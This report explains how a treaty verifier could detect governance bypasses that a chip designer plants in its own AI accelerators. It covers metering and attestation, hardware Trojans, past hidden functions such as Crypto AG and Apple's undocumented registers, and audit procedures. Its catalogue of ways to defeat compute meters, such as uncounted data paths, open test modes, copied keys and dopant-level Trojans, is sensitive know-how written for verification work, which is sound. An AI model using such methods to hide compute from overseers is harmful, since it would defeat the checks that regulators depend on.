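# Detecting governance bypasses that a chip designer builds into its own AI accelerators

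## What on-chip governance features do and how a chip is made

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic that trains and runs neural networks. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Several proposals for regulating AI, or for verifying a treaty about it, would build governance features into these chips. These features are logic that measures, reports or limits what the operator does with the chip. A governance bypass is any path, mode, key or state that lets the chip compute without such a feature correctly recording, reporting or limiting the work. Owners, smugglers and manufacturers could all try to create one, but the designer, the company that specifies the chip's logic and layout, is in the best position to do so. Some large AI developers now both design and run their own chips. A verifier is an outside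 party, such as a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state, that must find any such bypass and judge whether the governance features work as declared.

Regulators took an interest in chips because computation can be measured. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part). A US executive order, in force until January 2025, made developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that such rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Chips look like a good place to add such a check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone can copy data and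 algorithms, whereas advanced chips are physical objects that come from a handful of companies.

### Metering, attestation and licensing

Metering means counting the computation a chip performs. The cheapest published proposal, from a RAND report that Ansari summarises, uses counters already on the chip. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, keeps running totals of floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw and traffic over its links to other chips. The proposal would add logic that compares such totals with a maximum set in a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest of three metering architectures against a determined adversary, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them for debugging. The other two would spread small meters across the whole chip, or put a guard processor between the chip and the outside world.

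None of the three is close to deployment. Ansari classifies 20 hardware-level mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and grades each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. Ansari grades on-chip metering as requiring R&D, which means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The only mechanisms graded speculative on technical grounds are chip-level caps on networking and a scheme in which several parties must cryptographically approve a training run before it starts. Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspection all count as deployable now. So the mechanisms that a treaty would need most, including metering, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in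 use had them. The grades take the more cautious view where sources disagree. Because they come from a literature review, they would not reflect a prototype that a company has not disclosed.

Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about its identity, its firmware or its recorded measurements. It depends on a root of trust, the block that holds the chip's secret key. Nvidia's H100 GPU already has one. Nvidia fuses keys into each GPU during manufacturing. When the GPU starts, it checks its firmware's signature before running the firmware. It can then issue a signed report on its state, which a protected environment on the server's main processor checks. The commercial purpose is to reassure cloud customers who share machines with strangers.

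Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, has proposed a similar arrangement for training runs, which Ansari also describes. Firmware on the chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network's weights and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. The chip would store the hashes or send them to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later collect the logs from a sample of chips and test them against the developer's account of the training run, using a computing cluster that both sides accept as neutral. Shavit left secure and efficient protocols for this test to future work, and Ansari grades the idea as requiring R&D. Ansari grades remote attestation on existing commercial hardware as near-term, provided it doesn't have to withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

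A valid attestation signature proves which key signed a report, but it doesn't prove that the counter behind the report counted everything. This limit matters a lot when the chip's designer is dishonest.

Usage licensing goes a step further and makes an unauthorised chip stop working. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each accelerator. Every block controls some simple but indispensable piece of logic, for instance an adder, or a switch that routes data left or right. The blocks work like a dead man's switch, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that sits in an unknown, shielded building:

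1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that particular nonce with a private key kept off the chip.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into its circuit and, if the two fit, raises the allowance by a set amount.
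5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 4 × 10^8 of the H100's 8 × 10^10 transistors, or 0.5%. An owner can't reuse an old licence, because each licence is valid for only one nonce. If the authoriser has already issued about 3.6 × 10^13 licences, the chance that a new nonce matches the nonce of an earlier licence is 3.6 × 10^13 / 2^128, or roughly 10^-25.

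Petrie's scheme exists only as a design, and Ansari gives hardware off-switches the same "requires R&D" grade as metering. Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them, but the scheme's resistance to a hostile owner with a laboratory has not been tested. The scheme's allowance, which counts down, also serves as a meter, but it counts only the operations that pass through a block. Petrie therefore wants auditors to check the physical layout to make sure that every path for computation or data runs through several blocks.

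### From specification to silicon

A chip's design passes through a series of forms before the chip is manufactured, and the designer can alter a governance feature in any of them.

Chip design begins with a specification, a document that describes in words and diagrams what the chip should do. Engineers turn it into RTL (register-transfer level), source code that describes what each storage element will hold after the next clock cycle. RTL reads somewhat like a computer program, and it is the last form of the chip that a person can follow without a lot of help from software. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then positions each gate and draws the wires, producing the layout, a geometric drawing of the transistors and the layers of metal wiring above them. The layout of a large accelerator contains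 tens of billions of transistors or more.

The layout goes to a foundry, the company that manufactures the chip. The foundry uses the layout to make a set of masks, patterned plates for printing the layers one after another onto a silicon wafer. Production takes months, and a mistake in the masks is expensive to correct, so designers do much of their checking before they send the layout.

Firmware and keys come later. Firmware is the low-level code that starts the chip and runs its internal controllers, and the designer can usually replace it long after the chip has gone into service. Somebody also has to put a secret key into each chip, typically by burning fuses that can't be reset. The separate signing keys, which are used to authorize the firmware a chip will accept, have to be guarded too.

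For a chip like Nvidia's, the designer controls most of this, but other companies buy the product and do much of the AI training on it. Google's TPU shows the other arrangement. The division of labour looks roughly like this, going by what Google and its suppliers have made public and by press reports:

| Stage | Who controls it for a TPU |
|---|---|
| Specification | Google |
| RTL | Google, with some ready-made blocks from suppliers |
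| Netlist and layout | Google together with a design partner, for most generations Broadcom |
| Masks and silicon | TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry |
| Firmware | Google |
| Keys | Google sets the rules, whoever physically loads the keys |
| Operation | Google, in its own data centres, for its own models and for cloud customers |

The outside companies in the table work to Google's specifications. TSMC has to print the layout accurately, but it can do that without knowing what any of the logic is for. Broadcom sees more because it handles the whole design when it turns the RTL into a layout, but it also has an incentive to satisfy Google as a customer. There is no public evidence that Google has built a bypass into its chips. The example matters because, if a treaty capped training compute, the company with a reason to under-report its use would also have designed the meter, signed the firmware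 and run the machines. A buyer of Nvidia's chips with the same motive would have to attack another company's design.

### Hardware Trojans and the missing reference

Engineers call hidden malicious logic in a chip a hardware Trojan. It usually has two parts. The trigger waits for a rare condition, such as a particular data value, an odd sequence of instructions or a counter reaching some large number, and because the condition is rare, ordinary testing is unlikely to set it off. The payload does the harm once the trigger fires. In most of the research literature the payload leaks a key, corrupts a result or disables the chip. On a metered accelerator it could be much duller than that, and merely hold the counter still while the arithmetic carries on. (A Trojan is also only one way to make a bypass. A leftover test mode or a spare signing key might do as well, with no hidden logic at all.)

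Research on Trojans grew out of a worry about foundries. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, warned that chip manufacturing was moving abroad, where the US military could not observe it. Most work since then has assumed that the designer is honest and the foundry might not be. Some research distrusts the suppliers of ready-made design blocks, but even there the company that combines the blocks into a chip is generally the one trying to find the Trojan. When the goal is to detect a bypass that a designer built into its own accelerator, the designer is the suspect and the foundry may well be honest.

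The reversal removes the field's most useful tool, the golden reference, which is a design or chip known to be free of Trojans. With an honest designer, an inspector can compare finished chips with the designer's layout and treat any difference as a possible Trojan. That comparison can't reveal a bypass that the designer wrote into the RTL, because the bypass carries through to the netlist, the layout and the silicon, and the chip therefore matches its layout.

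The verifier can still compare the chip with its specification, for instance with the claim that every floating-point operation raises the count. But that claim is about behaviour, so the verifier has to understand the design well enough to tell whether it is true.

This case has had little attention, even from Petrie, who takes it seriously. The main adversary in Petrie's paper is a clandestine, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious version of the threat model adds states, which may be involved in chip design and manufacture. Petrie gives one sentence of advice on backdoors added at either stage, which is to audit the final design and then take apart and image a statistical sample of the manufactured chips. The audit addresses backdoors added by the designer, and the imaging addresses those added by the foundry. These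 seem the right measures, but imaging can only establish that the chips match the design the auditors approved. A backdoor they missed would be in both the layout and the images, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have so far worked on a different problem, smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on exported advanced AI chips so that officials can find out whether the chips have ended up in China or another forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

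By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. As of 4 December the final text of the package had not come out, so the Act was not yet law and its wording could still change.

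The March committee text is the best guide to what the Chip Security Act would require. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the text's main provisions at length. The text defines a chip security mechanism as one based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, which is broad enough to include periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to choose a mechanism and require it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chip itself. For location signals, a trusted server could send the chip a cryptographic challenge and measure how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light,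 the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

None of these provisions requires anyone to check the designer. They apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so they don't cover an accelerator that its designer runs in an American data centre. They concern a chip's location, not how much computing it does there. The duty to report covers cases where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of the possession of prohibited parties, including cases with evidence of tampering. But a designer's bypass could make the mechanism give a false confirmation, which would leave no failure to report. The two companion bills, as Faisal describes them, restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

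The authorities also depend on designers for basic facts, such as whether the tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that they could of course do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced a new condition for its foreign customers among the specialised AI cloud companies. They will have to run Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can keep track of chips so that American officials can audit them, which means the audits would rely on Nvidia's own software for information about its chips.

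## Defining the bypasses a verifier must rule out

A promise that a chip contains no backdoor is hard to test because it covers everything the chip might do. Engineers normally test only whether a chip does what its specification requires, and a chip can pass all of those tests while also doing something else. So the verifier must first replace the promise with a few claims about the governance feature, each specific enough that an observation could prove it false.

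### An example accelerator and four claims

A simple hypothetical accelerator can show what the claims should be. Its matrix units multiply grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training a neural network. A meter counts the operations these units perform, and the root of trust signs the total when the verifier asks for it. The chip also has a test mode, in which factory engineers can read and set its internal storage directly to look for manufacturing defects. After testing, the factory burns fuses that should close the test mode permanently. Any mode the chip can enter after the fuses are burned is a production mode.

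The designer would have to make four claims about this chip:

1. The meter counts every operation.
2. Nothing can lower the count or overwrite it.
3. The value that the root of trust signs is the true count.
4. No production mode suspends the first three claims.

Suppose the chip completes n(t) operations in clock cycle t, and C(T) is the meter's count after T cycles, starting from zero. Claims 1 and 2 together mean that C(T) ≥ n(1) + n(2) + … + n(T). Claim 3 means that the signed value equals C(T), and claim 4 means that all of this holds in every state the chip can reach after the factory burns the fuses. If all four claims are true, the signed total can't be lower than the number of operations the chip has completed. It could still be too high, but an operator facing a compute limit has a strong incentive to report that fault. Software can sometimes prove claims written in this form by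 property checking.

The wording leaves room for evasion unless its terms are defined precisely. Engineers usually count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a meter that counts the pair as one would halve the reported total. At 10^15 operations per second, roughly an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, a 64-bit counter reaches its maximum of about 1.8 × 10^19 in five hours and restarts from zero. Claim 2 would then be false even though nobody had hidden anything. A 96-bit counter would last more than two million years. The signature must also cover a fresh random number chosen by the verifier, to show that the signed value is current. Otherwise, the operator could resubmit last month's report, which has a lower total.

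All four claims concern a chip the verifier knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, RAND working paper) splits the search for undeclared computing into accounting for the use of known data centres and making sure that nobody has hidden ones. An accurate meter helps with the first problem but is no use against a warehouse of undeclared chips.

### Classes of bypass

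A bypass makes at least one of the claims false. The table sorts possible bypasses by where the fault would lie in the example accelerator.

| Class | What it would be on the example accelerator | Claims it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncounted data path | A circuit that can multiply matrices but has no connection to the meter | 1 (counting) |
| Test or debug mode | A test mode that the fuses don't fully close | 4 (modes), and through it any of the others |
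| Undocumented register | A storage location, missing from the documentation, that pauses the meter or changes its total | 1 (counting) or 2 (overwriting) |
| Copied key | A second copy of the chip's secret key, held by someone who can sign any number with it | 3 (signing) |
| Altered firmware | Firmware that resets the meter or hands the root of trust a smaller number | 1, 2 or 3, depending on what the firmware can reach |
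| False performance specification | Matrix units that do more work per instruction than the designer declares | 1 (counting), if the meter counts instructions |
| Change below the logic level | A transistor that behaves differently from the gate in the netlist | Any |

Besides matrix units, accelerators generally contain other arithmetic circuits for simpler jobs, such as adding two lists of numbers. These circuits can also multiply matrices, but more slowly. A designer who openly describes them but does not meter them has created an uncounted data path, which the verifier will miss if the audit covers only the meter.

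A designer can also bypass a meter that counts operations by giving a false performance specification. Suppose the designer declares that one instruction multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices, which takes 2 × 16³ = 8,192 operations, so the meter adds 8,192 each time the instruction runs. If the hardware actually multiplies 32 × 32 matrices, each instruction performs 65,536 operations and the meter misses seven-eighths of them. Understating the chip's top speed does some harm even if the meter counts correctly, because a verifier who wants to compare the count with the most operations the chip could have performed while running needs the real speed.

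Copied keys are hard to detect because the fault isn't in the chip. *ZTEE*, an essay on hardware supply chains by the cryptocurrency infrastructure company Flashbots, points out that a hardware Trojan has to exist physically, so an inspector may be able to see it, whereas a chip whose key has been copied may look exactly like one whose key is secret. A manufacturer that generates the key outside the chip and then loads it can keep a copy. Only controls on how the key is generated can help, and the same is true of the keys that sign firmware.

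Flashbots also considers comparing chips with one another and flagging any that differ. That works if someone tampered with only a few of them. If the designer built in the Trojan, every chip has the same one, so the comparison shows no difference.

A designer can build a bypass below the logic level, in the silicon itself. A layout consists largely of standard cells, ready-drawn gates that software places by the million. How a gate's transistors conduct depends on dopants, which are traces of other elements in the silicon. Changing the dopants can alter what the gate does while every visible wire stays in place. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines how far libraries of standard cells lend themselves to silicon-level Trojans. A dishonest designer has easier options in the RTL, but if auditors have already approved the RTL, the silicon level may be the most attractive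 place left, particularly if the foundry cooperates.

### Four hidden functions that came to light

No one has publicly documented a designer's bypass in an AI accelerator, but four well-documented cases from other devices give some idea of how outsiders find hidden functions. Because all four were found, they probably make discovery look easier than it is.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, is the case with proven intent. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) used a classified CIA history to show that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly controlled the company from 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes government records, the two agencies paid $5.75 million for the company. Under a handshake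 deal from the early 1950s, the US had already been deciding which countries received breakable machines. The CIA bought out the Germans in the early 1990s and continued the operation until 2018.

As Gizmodo explains, the agencies made the machines' encryption weak enough to break. They did not add a secret switch, so comparing a machine with its approved design would have shown no difference. The equivalent on the example accelerator would be a specification that defines "operation" to exclude some of the chip's work.

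Crypto's own engineers noticed the weaknesses. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed them for customers in Syria without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the US National Security Agency (NSA) complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic. Mengia Caflisch, hired in 1978, tested the machines with a colleague, who told Miller they became convinced they could break one by comparing 100 characters of enciphered text with the original. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't break the encryption. Executives stopped production after 50 machines and sold those to banks.

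Outside investigators did worse. Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995 and gave up without establishing who owned it, although the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the findings of the parliamentary committee that reviewed the affair. The committee believes that Swiss authorities never received weak machines from Crypto AG, because they could inspect what they bought and influence its design. It concluded that only suppliers who develop and manufacture in Switzerland allow this. But a second Swiss supplier, which the broadcaster SRF later named as Omnisec, did sell insecure equipment to the federal government, and officials did not realise this until some time between 2002 and 2008. Access to the designer seems to have helped a great deal with Crypto AG,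 but for a long time it did not help officials detect Omnisec's insecure equipment.

The motive is much less clear for a backdoor in contactless access cards, the kind that open hotel rooms. In 2020, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released a card with improved defences against known attacks. While trying to break it, Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, used fuzzing, which means sending a device many unusual inputs and watching for unexpected replies. The card responded to authentication commands that it should have rejected, and these commands required their own key. Quarkslab (2024), the security company where Teuwen works, says that one key works on every card of that model, and that anyone who knows it can recover all of the owner's keys after a few minutes with the card.

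Fudan's older model had a similar function, with a different key, from at least 2007, so the function had survived for some 17 years. Teuwen then found that the older key also worked on old cards from two European manufacturers, NXP and Infineon, some of them from the 1990s. He draws no conclusion from this. Fudan may have copied the function along with the rest of a design, but copying can't be the whole explanation, because whoever gave the 2020 card a new key must have known what it was for. None of this shows whether the purpose was spying, factory testing or recovering locked cards.

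Apple's case came to light when Kaspersky, a Russian security company, analyzed spyware that had been used on its researchers' iPhones. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) found that one step of the attack got past a hardware protection for sensitive memory by writing to registers that no one outside Apple seemed to know existed. They searched Apple's firmware, its published source code and the files that list the chip's components, and found no reference to the registers. The function these registers controlled was in five generations of iPhone chip, the A12 to the A16, and in the M1 chip for Macs. The first A12 phones went on sale in 2018, and Apple blocked access to the registers with a software update in July 2023, nearly five years later.

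Larin and colleagues guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory used the registers for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included them by mistake. In January 2024 they added a finding by the hardware specialist Hector Martin that the apparent secret code protecting the function was an error-correcting code, the kind memory circuits use to repair faulty bits. The function is therefore most likely a tool for debugging the chip's cache, its small, fast memory. It is still unknown how the attackers learned to use it, or whether anyone at Apple intended it to remain usable in phones on sale.

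The closest parallel to a governance feature is a limit that Nvidia put on one of its own GPUs, the RTX 3060. When the card launched in February 2021, it halved its speed whenever it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave some cards for gamers. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia had told reporters that the limit depended on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware, and not on driver software alone.

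The limit lasted less than a month. In March Nvidia released a test version of its driver that removed the limit in some configurations, and two German technology sites confirmed that cards with this driver mined at full speed. Smith reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021) that the card accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's signature. Nvidia said that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but the driver had no expiry date and miners could keep sharing copies. Nobody has shown that the release was deliberate, but a deliberate release might have left much the same public evidence. Similarly, a signature check on the example accelerator's firmware can block changes made by others, but not changes made by the company that holds the signing key.

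### Deliberate bypasses and exploitable mistakes

A verifier deciding whether a chip passes should probably treat a deliberate bypass and an exploitable mistake alike, because either one makes a claim false and lets the operator under-report by the same amount. The distinction matters even less when the designer runs the chips, because its own engineers are the people most likely to discover a mistake. If they find one after the chips are in service and say nothing, the company can use it as a bypass even though nobody planned it.

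Intent is also very hard to establish. It is settled in only one of the four cases, Crypto AG, and the proof came from the intelligence agencies' own histories. Kaspersky's researchers knew in detail how the Apple registers behaved but still couldn't tell what they were for. A rule that was lenient towards mistakes would reward a designer for disguising a bypass as a forgotten debugging tool.

There is a serious case against treating accidental flaws the same as deliberate bypasses. Every large chip has bugs, and designers routinely publish lists of known ones for chips already on sale. If every exploitable flaw counts as cheating, no accelerator will pass, and an honest company that finds a flaw will be tempted to keep quiet about it. A deliberate bypass is also a reason to doubt the company's other chips and everything else it has declared, whereas a mistake mostly calls for a repair. Between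 states, a false accusation of cheating could wreck the agreement the chips were meant to support.

The two also call for different searches. Fuzzing exposed the function in Fudan's cards quickly because nothing prevented the card from responding. It would probably have missed a Trojan with a rare trigger. Surviving a long hunt for bugs is therefore good evidence that a chip is free of mistakes, but fairly weak evidence that it is free of sabotage.

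These are good reasons to vary the search and the penalty, but they don't make a false count acceptable. A better way to handle harmless bugs is to judge each flaw by how much computation it could hide. If a flaw hides a fraction f of the operations, the real total is the reported total divided by (1 − f). For a reported total of 10^26 operations, the real total is 1.001 × 10^26 if f is 0.1%, which a treaty could tolerate, but 10^27 if f is 90%. The verifier should use the worst-case f, not the average, because an operator who knows about the flaw can choose workloads that always trigger it.

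A duty to declare would further protect honest designers. Before the audit, the designer would list every test mode, register and signing key, and could correct the list without penalty until the audit ended. An undeclared function that breaks a claim would then count against the designer, whatever the explanation. Under such a rule, Apple would have had to list its registers among its debugging tools, and someone would have had to check that production phones couldn't reach them.

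### Choosing a level of assurance

No realistic amount of checking can make the four claims certain, so the verifier has to decide how much evidence to require and for which chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a proposal published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in April, recommends basing this on how critical a chip is, starting with the products and workflows where a successful attack would do the most damage. It considers attacks at every stage from design to manufacturing and finds no single countermeasure that protects well enough, so it recommends layering several. To get past the industry's secrecy, it suggests neutral third-party authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing.

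The US military is developing its own scale of assurance levels for custom chips. Rambus, an American chip company, describes the first of three planned reports on these levels, which gives a catalogue of threats and a set of best practices for "Level of Assurance 1". As a customer, the military can normally expect a supplier to want its chips to work, but a treaty verifier can't assume that.

For a limit on training, criticality depends largely on the number of chips affected. A run of 10^26 operations, at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. To hide a run of that size, someone tampering with finished chips would have to alter thousands of them, whereas a designer could put the bypass in every chip by adding it to the design once. This is a reason to put the design of any accelerator made in such quantities in the highest tier,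 while inspectors examine only a sample of the individual chips.

If less powerful chips receive lighter checks, a designer has an incentive to understate a chip's performance in its specification and so avoid the audit that would have found the other bypasses. The verifier would have to measure the speed of every chip model independently before assigning it to a tier.

The level can be lower where other evidence is available. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of features built into the chip. Two use separate devices to intercept data passing between chips or to measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues warn that operators could probably get around both the on-chip features and the separate devices until research has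 made substantial progress, and they list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for the on-chip layer. Whistleblower programmes need much less preparation. Crypto AG's engineers suspected the truth in the 1970s, about forty years before the public learned it, but had no outside inspector to tell.

The verifier also has to choose the tier early. If it assigns a chip to the highest tier after the chip has been on sale for three years, it can still cut open samples and ask for the RTL, but it can no longer observe key generation.

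## Auditing the design, the firmware and the signing keys

An audit of a chip in the highest tier begins with the designer's own files, ideally before the foundry makes the masks. Baker and colleagues divide the work into four steps, which on the example accelerator would look roughly like this:

1. The designer discloses the specification, RTL, netlist, layout and firmware source code, along with its list of test modes, registers and keys.
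2. The verifier establishes that the disclosed design is the real one. For firmware, it can ask the chip for a signed measurement. For the circuit, it has to take sample chips apart or watch the foundry make them.
3. Reviewers try to break the four claims about the meter. They read the code, run test cases, attack the design as a hostile operator would and, where a part is small enough, prove mathematically that it behaves as it should.
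4. The designer patches what it can, and the verifier revokes any key it no longer trusts. If the fault is in the silicon, the verifier may have to stop relying on the chip's meter and use other evidence.

The evidence for each layer of the system depends on the layer beneath it. Baker and colleagues think attesting to firmware is fairly straightforward, but only if the hardware that measures it is secure.

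A dishonest designer can interfere with every step. Most of the literature treats the owner of the design as the trusted party. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, does the same and explicitly sets aside the case of a customer who distrusts the designer. Baker and colleagues briefly discuss this case. They point to problems with key generation, firmware signing, the reference values used in attestation and the chip's declared performance, and say these may be solvable.

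### What the designer has to disclose

Designers guard their RTL closely because a rival could learn from it how they fit so much arithmetic into a given area of silicon. The verifier can ask for less than the full design, but the bypass may be in what it leaves out.

| Access | What auditors can check | Trade-secret cost to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Full RTL, handed over | All four claims, using the auditors' own tools | Very high, since a leaked copy can't be recalled |
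| Full RTL, in a secure room | All four claims, more slowly | Moderate: whatever the inspectors remember or smuggle out |
| Security blocks only (meter, root of trust, fuse controller) | Whether these blocks work correctly on the inputs they receive | Low, since the matrix units stay secret |
| Open-source security blocks | The same, with help from outside researchers | Close to zero for the blocks themselves |

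Auditors can't establish claim 1 with access to the security blocks alone, because tracing wires from the meter will never lead them to a data path that the meter doesn't count. They have to see every circuit that can multiply matrices, which are the circuits the designer most wants to hide.

A secure room is probably the best compromise for a chip in the highest tier. The designer would keep the files on machines with no outside connection, and inspectors would take out only the agreed findings. The room would need a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues cite 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores to run the software that works on a single modern chip design, and any AI model that helped with the review would also have to run inside the room.

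Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm designers less than it first appears. Thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, and designers benefit when disclosure gives customers more confidence in their products. The argument about theft seems weak for a new chip, since a stolen copy of an older design doesn't reveal what has changed. Baker and colleagues also mention technology that would let a verifier check a design without seeing it, but they warn that this is only as secure as the machines it runs on. The verifier would need some other reason to trust those machines.

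### Open-source roots of trust

OpenTitan and Caliptra are the best-known open designs for a root of trust. Google launched OpenTitan in 2019 with the non-profit lowRISC, and the project's first design was a small, complete security chip to go beside the main processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 as a block that designers can build into their own processors and accelerators, so it suits a governance feature better. Anyone can read the RTL and firmware of both, so a designer that adopts either one reveals almost no secrets.

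An open block proves little if the rest of the chip doesn't depend on it. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier would have to confirm that the root of trust is a working part of the chip and not a decoy. On the example accelerator, a genuine copy of Caliptra could sign the meter's total while some of the matrix units ran unmetered. Caliptra checks its own firmware, but it relies on the surrounding chip to supply the measurements of many other components, and it will sign those measurements even if they are false.

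Auditors can hold the root of trust in reset, or give it firmware with a bad signature, and check whether the matrix units still run. The chip fails if the units run, but a pass covers only the modes tested. Auditors still need to read the wiring around the root of trust to learn which signals start the matrix units, which circuits can write to the fuses and where the signed count comes from. The designer draws that wiring separately for each chip, so the open-source release doesn't include it.

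Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, where they used AI agents to review one block of NVDLA, an Nvidia accelerator with a published design. The block receives requests to read or change the accelerator's settings and forwards them to other units. The agents sent it 31 requests in simulation. It forwarded 30 without checking who had sent them and passed the other, which had an unused address, to a dummy unit. Hasan and colleagues don't conclude that NVDLA is vulnerable, because that depends on whether the rest of the chip allows untrusted software to reach the block, which they can't tell from the block alone.

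### Matching the disclosed design to the product

Reading source code is useful only if the designer built the product from it, and the British government struggled for years to confirm this for equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine equipment for British networks. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes how it worked. Huawei owned the centre, but its 39 staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services and could do their core work only on the centre's secure premises. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young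 checked every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

For much of that time the staff could read Huawei's source code but couldn't show that the equipment ran it. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* warns that Huawei could have submitted clean software for review and installed a version with a backdoor. The same model of equipment could also run different versions of the software in different parts of a network. Even without tampering, compiling the same code twice can give two different files, because a compiler, which turns source code into the binary that a machine runs, often inserts the date or folder names. The NCSC wanted Huawei to make its builds repeatable. According to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, the aim was for the centre to show routinely that the installed binary was equivalent to one built from its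 own copy of the source.

In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met the NCSC's standard for eight product builds and promised to meet it for every officially released carrier product it sold in Britain from that December.

The centre found many flaws, including critical vulnerabilities in equipment for home and office connections in 2019, which Huawei later fixed. That year the oversight board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). Two years later the board still saw no overall improvement in product quality.

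The Huawei centre is good evidence that a company will let a foreign government's experts read its source code for a decade if it needs to do so to keep its access to a market. It does little to show that such experts can rule out a backdoor, because software with many accidental flaws gives a dishonest supplier many places to hide a deliberate one. The British also had help from independent phone companies, which ran the equipment and had their own reasons to want it secure. A treaty verifier might lack such help. Even so, Huawei was late in meeting six of the centre's nine hardware requests in 2020, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. A chip treaty would need to give the verifier that choice and set deadlines for the designer.

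The verifier of an accelerator faces the same matching problem with firmware. As the chip starts, each stage of firmware computes a hash of the next stage before running it, and the root of trust combines the hashes into a running value:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings of data. The chip signs the final value, and the verifier compares it with a reference value for the approved firmware. If the designer supplied the reference, a match proves only that the chip is running what the designer intended. The verifier has to calculate the reference itself, from source code it has reviewed and compiled. Even a single stray date in the compiled file would change the hash. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and operator could produce the reference together, by emulating a compliant start-up on a system that keeps the operator's own code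 private.

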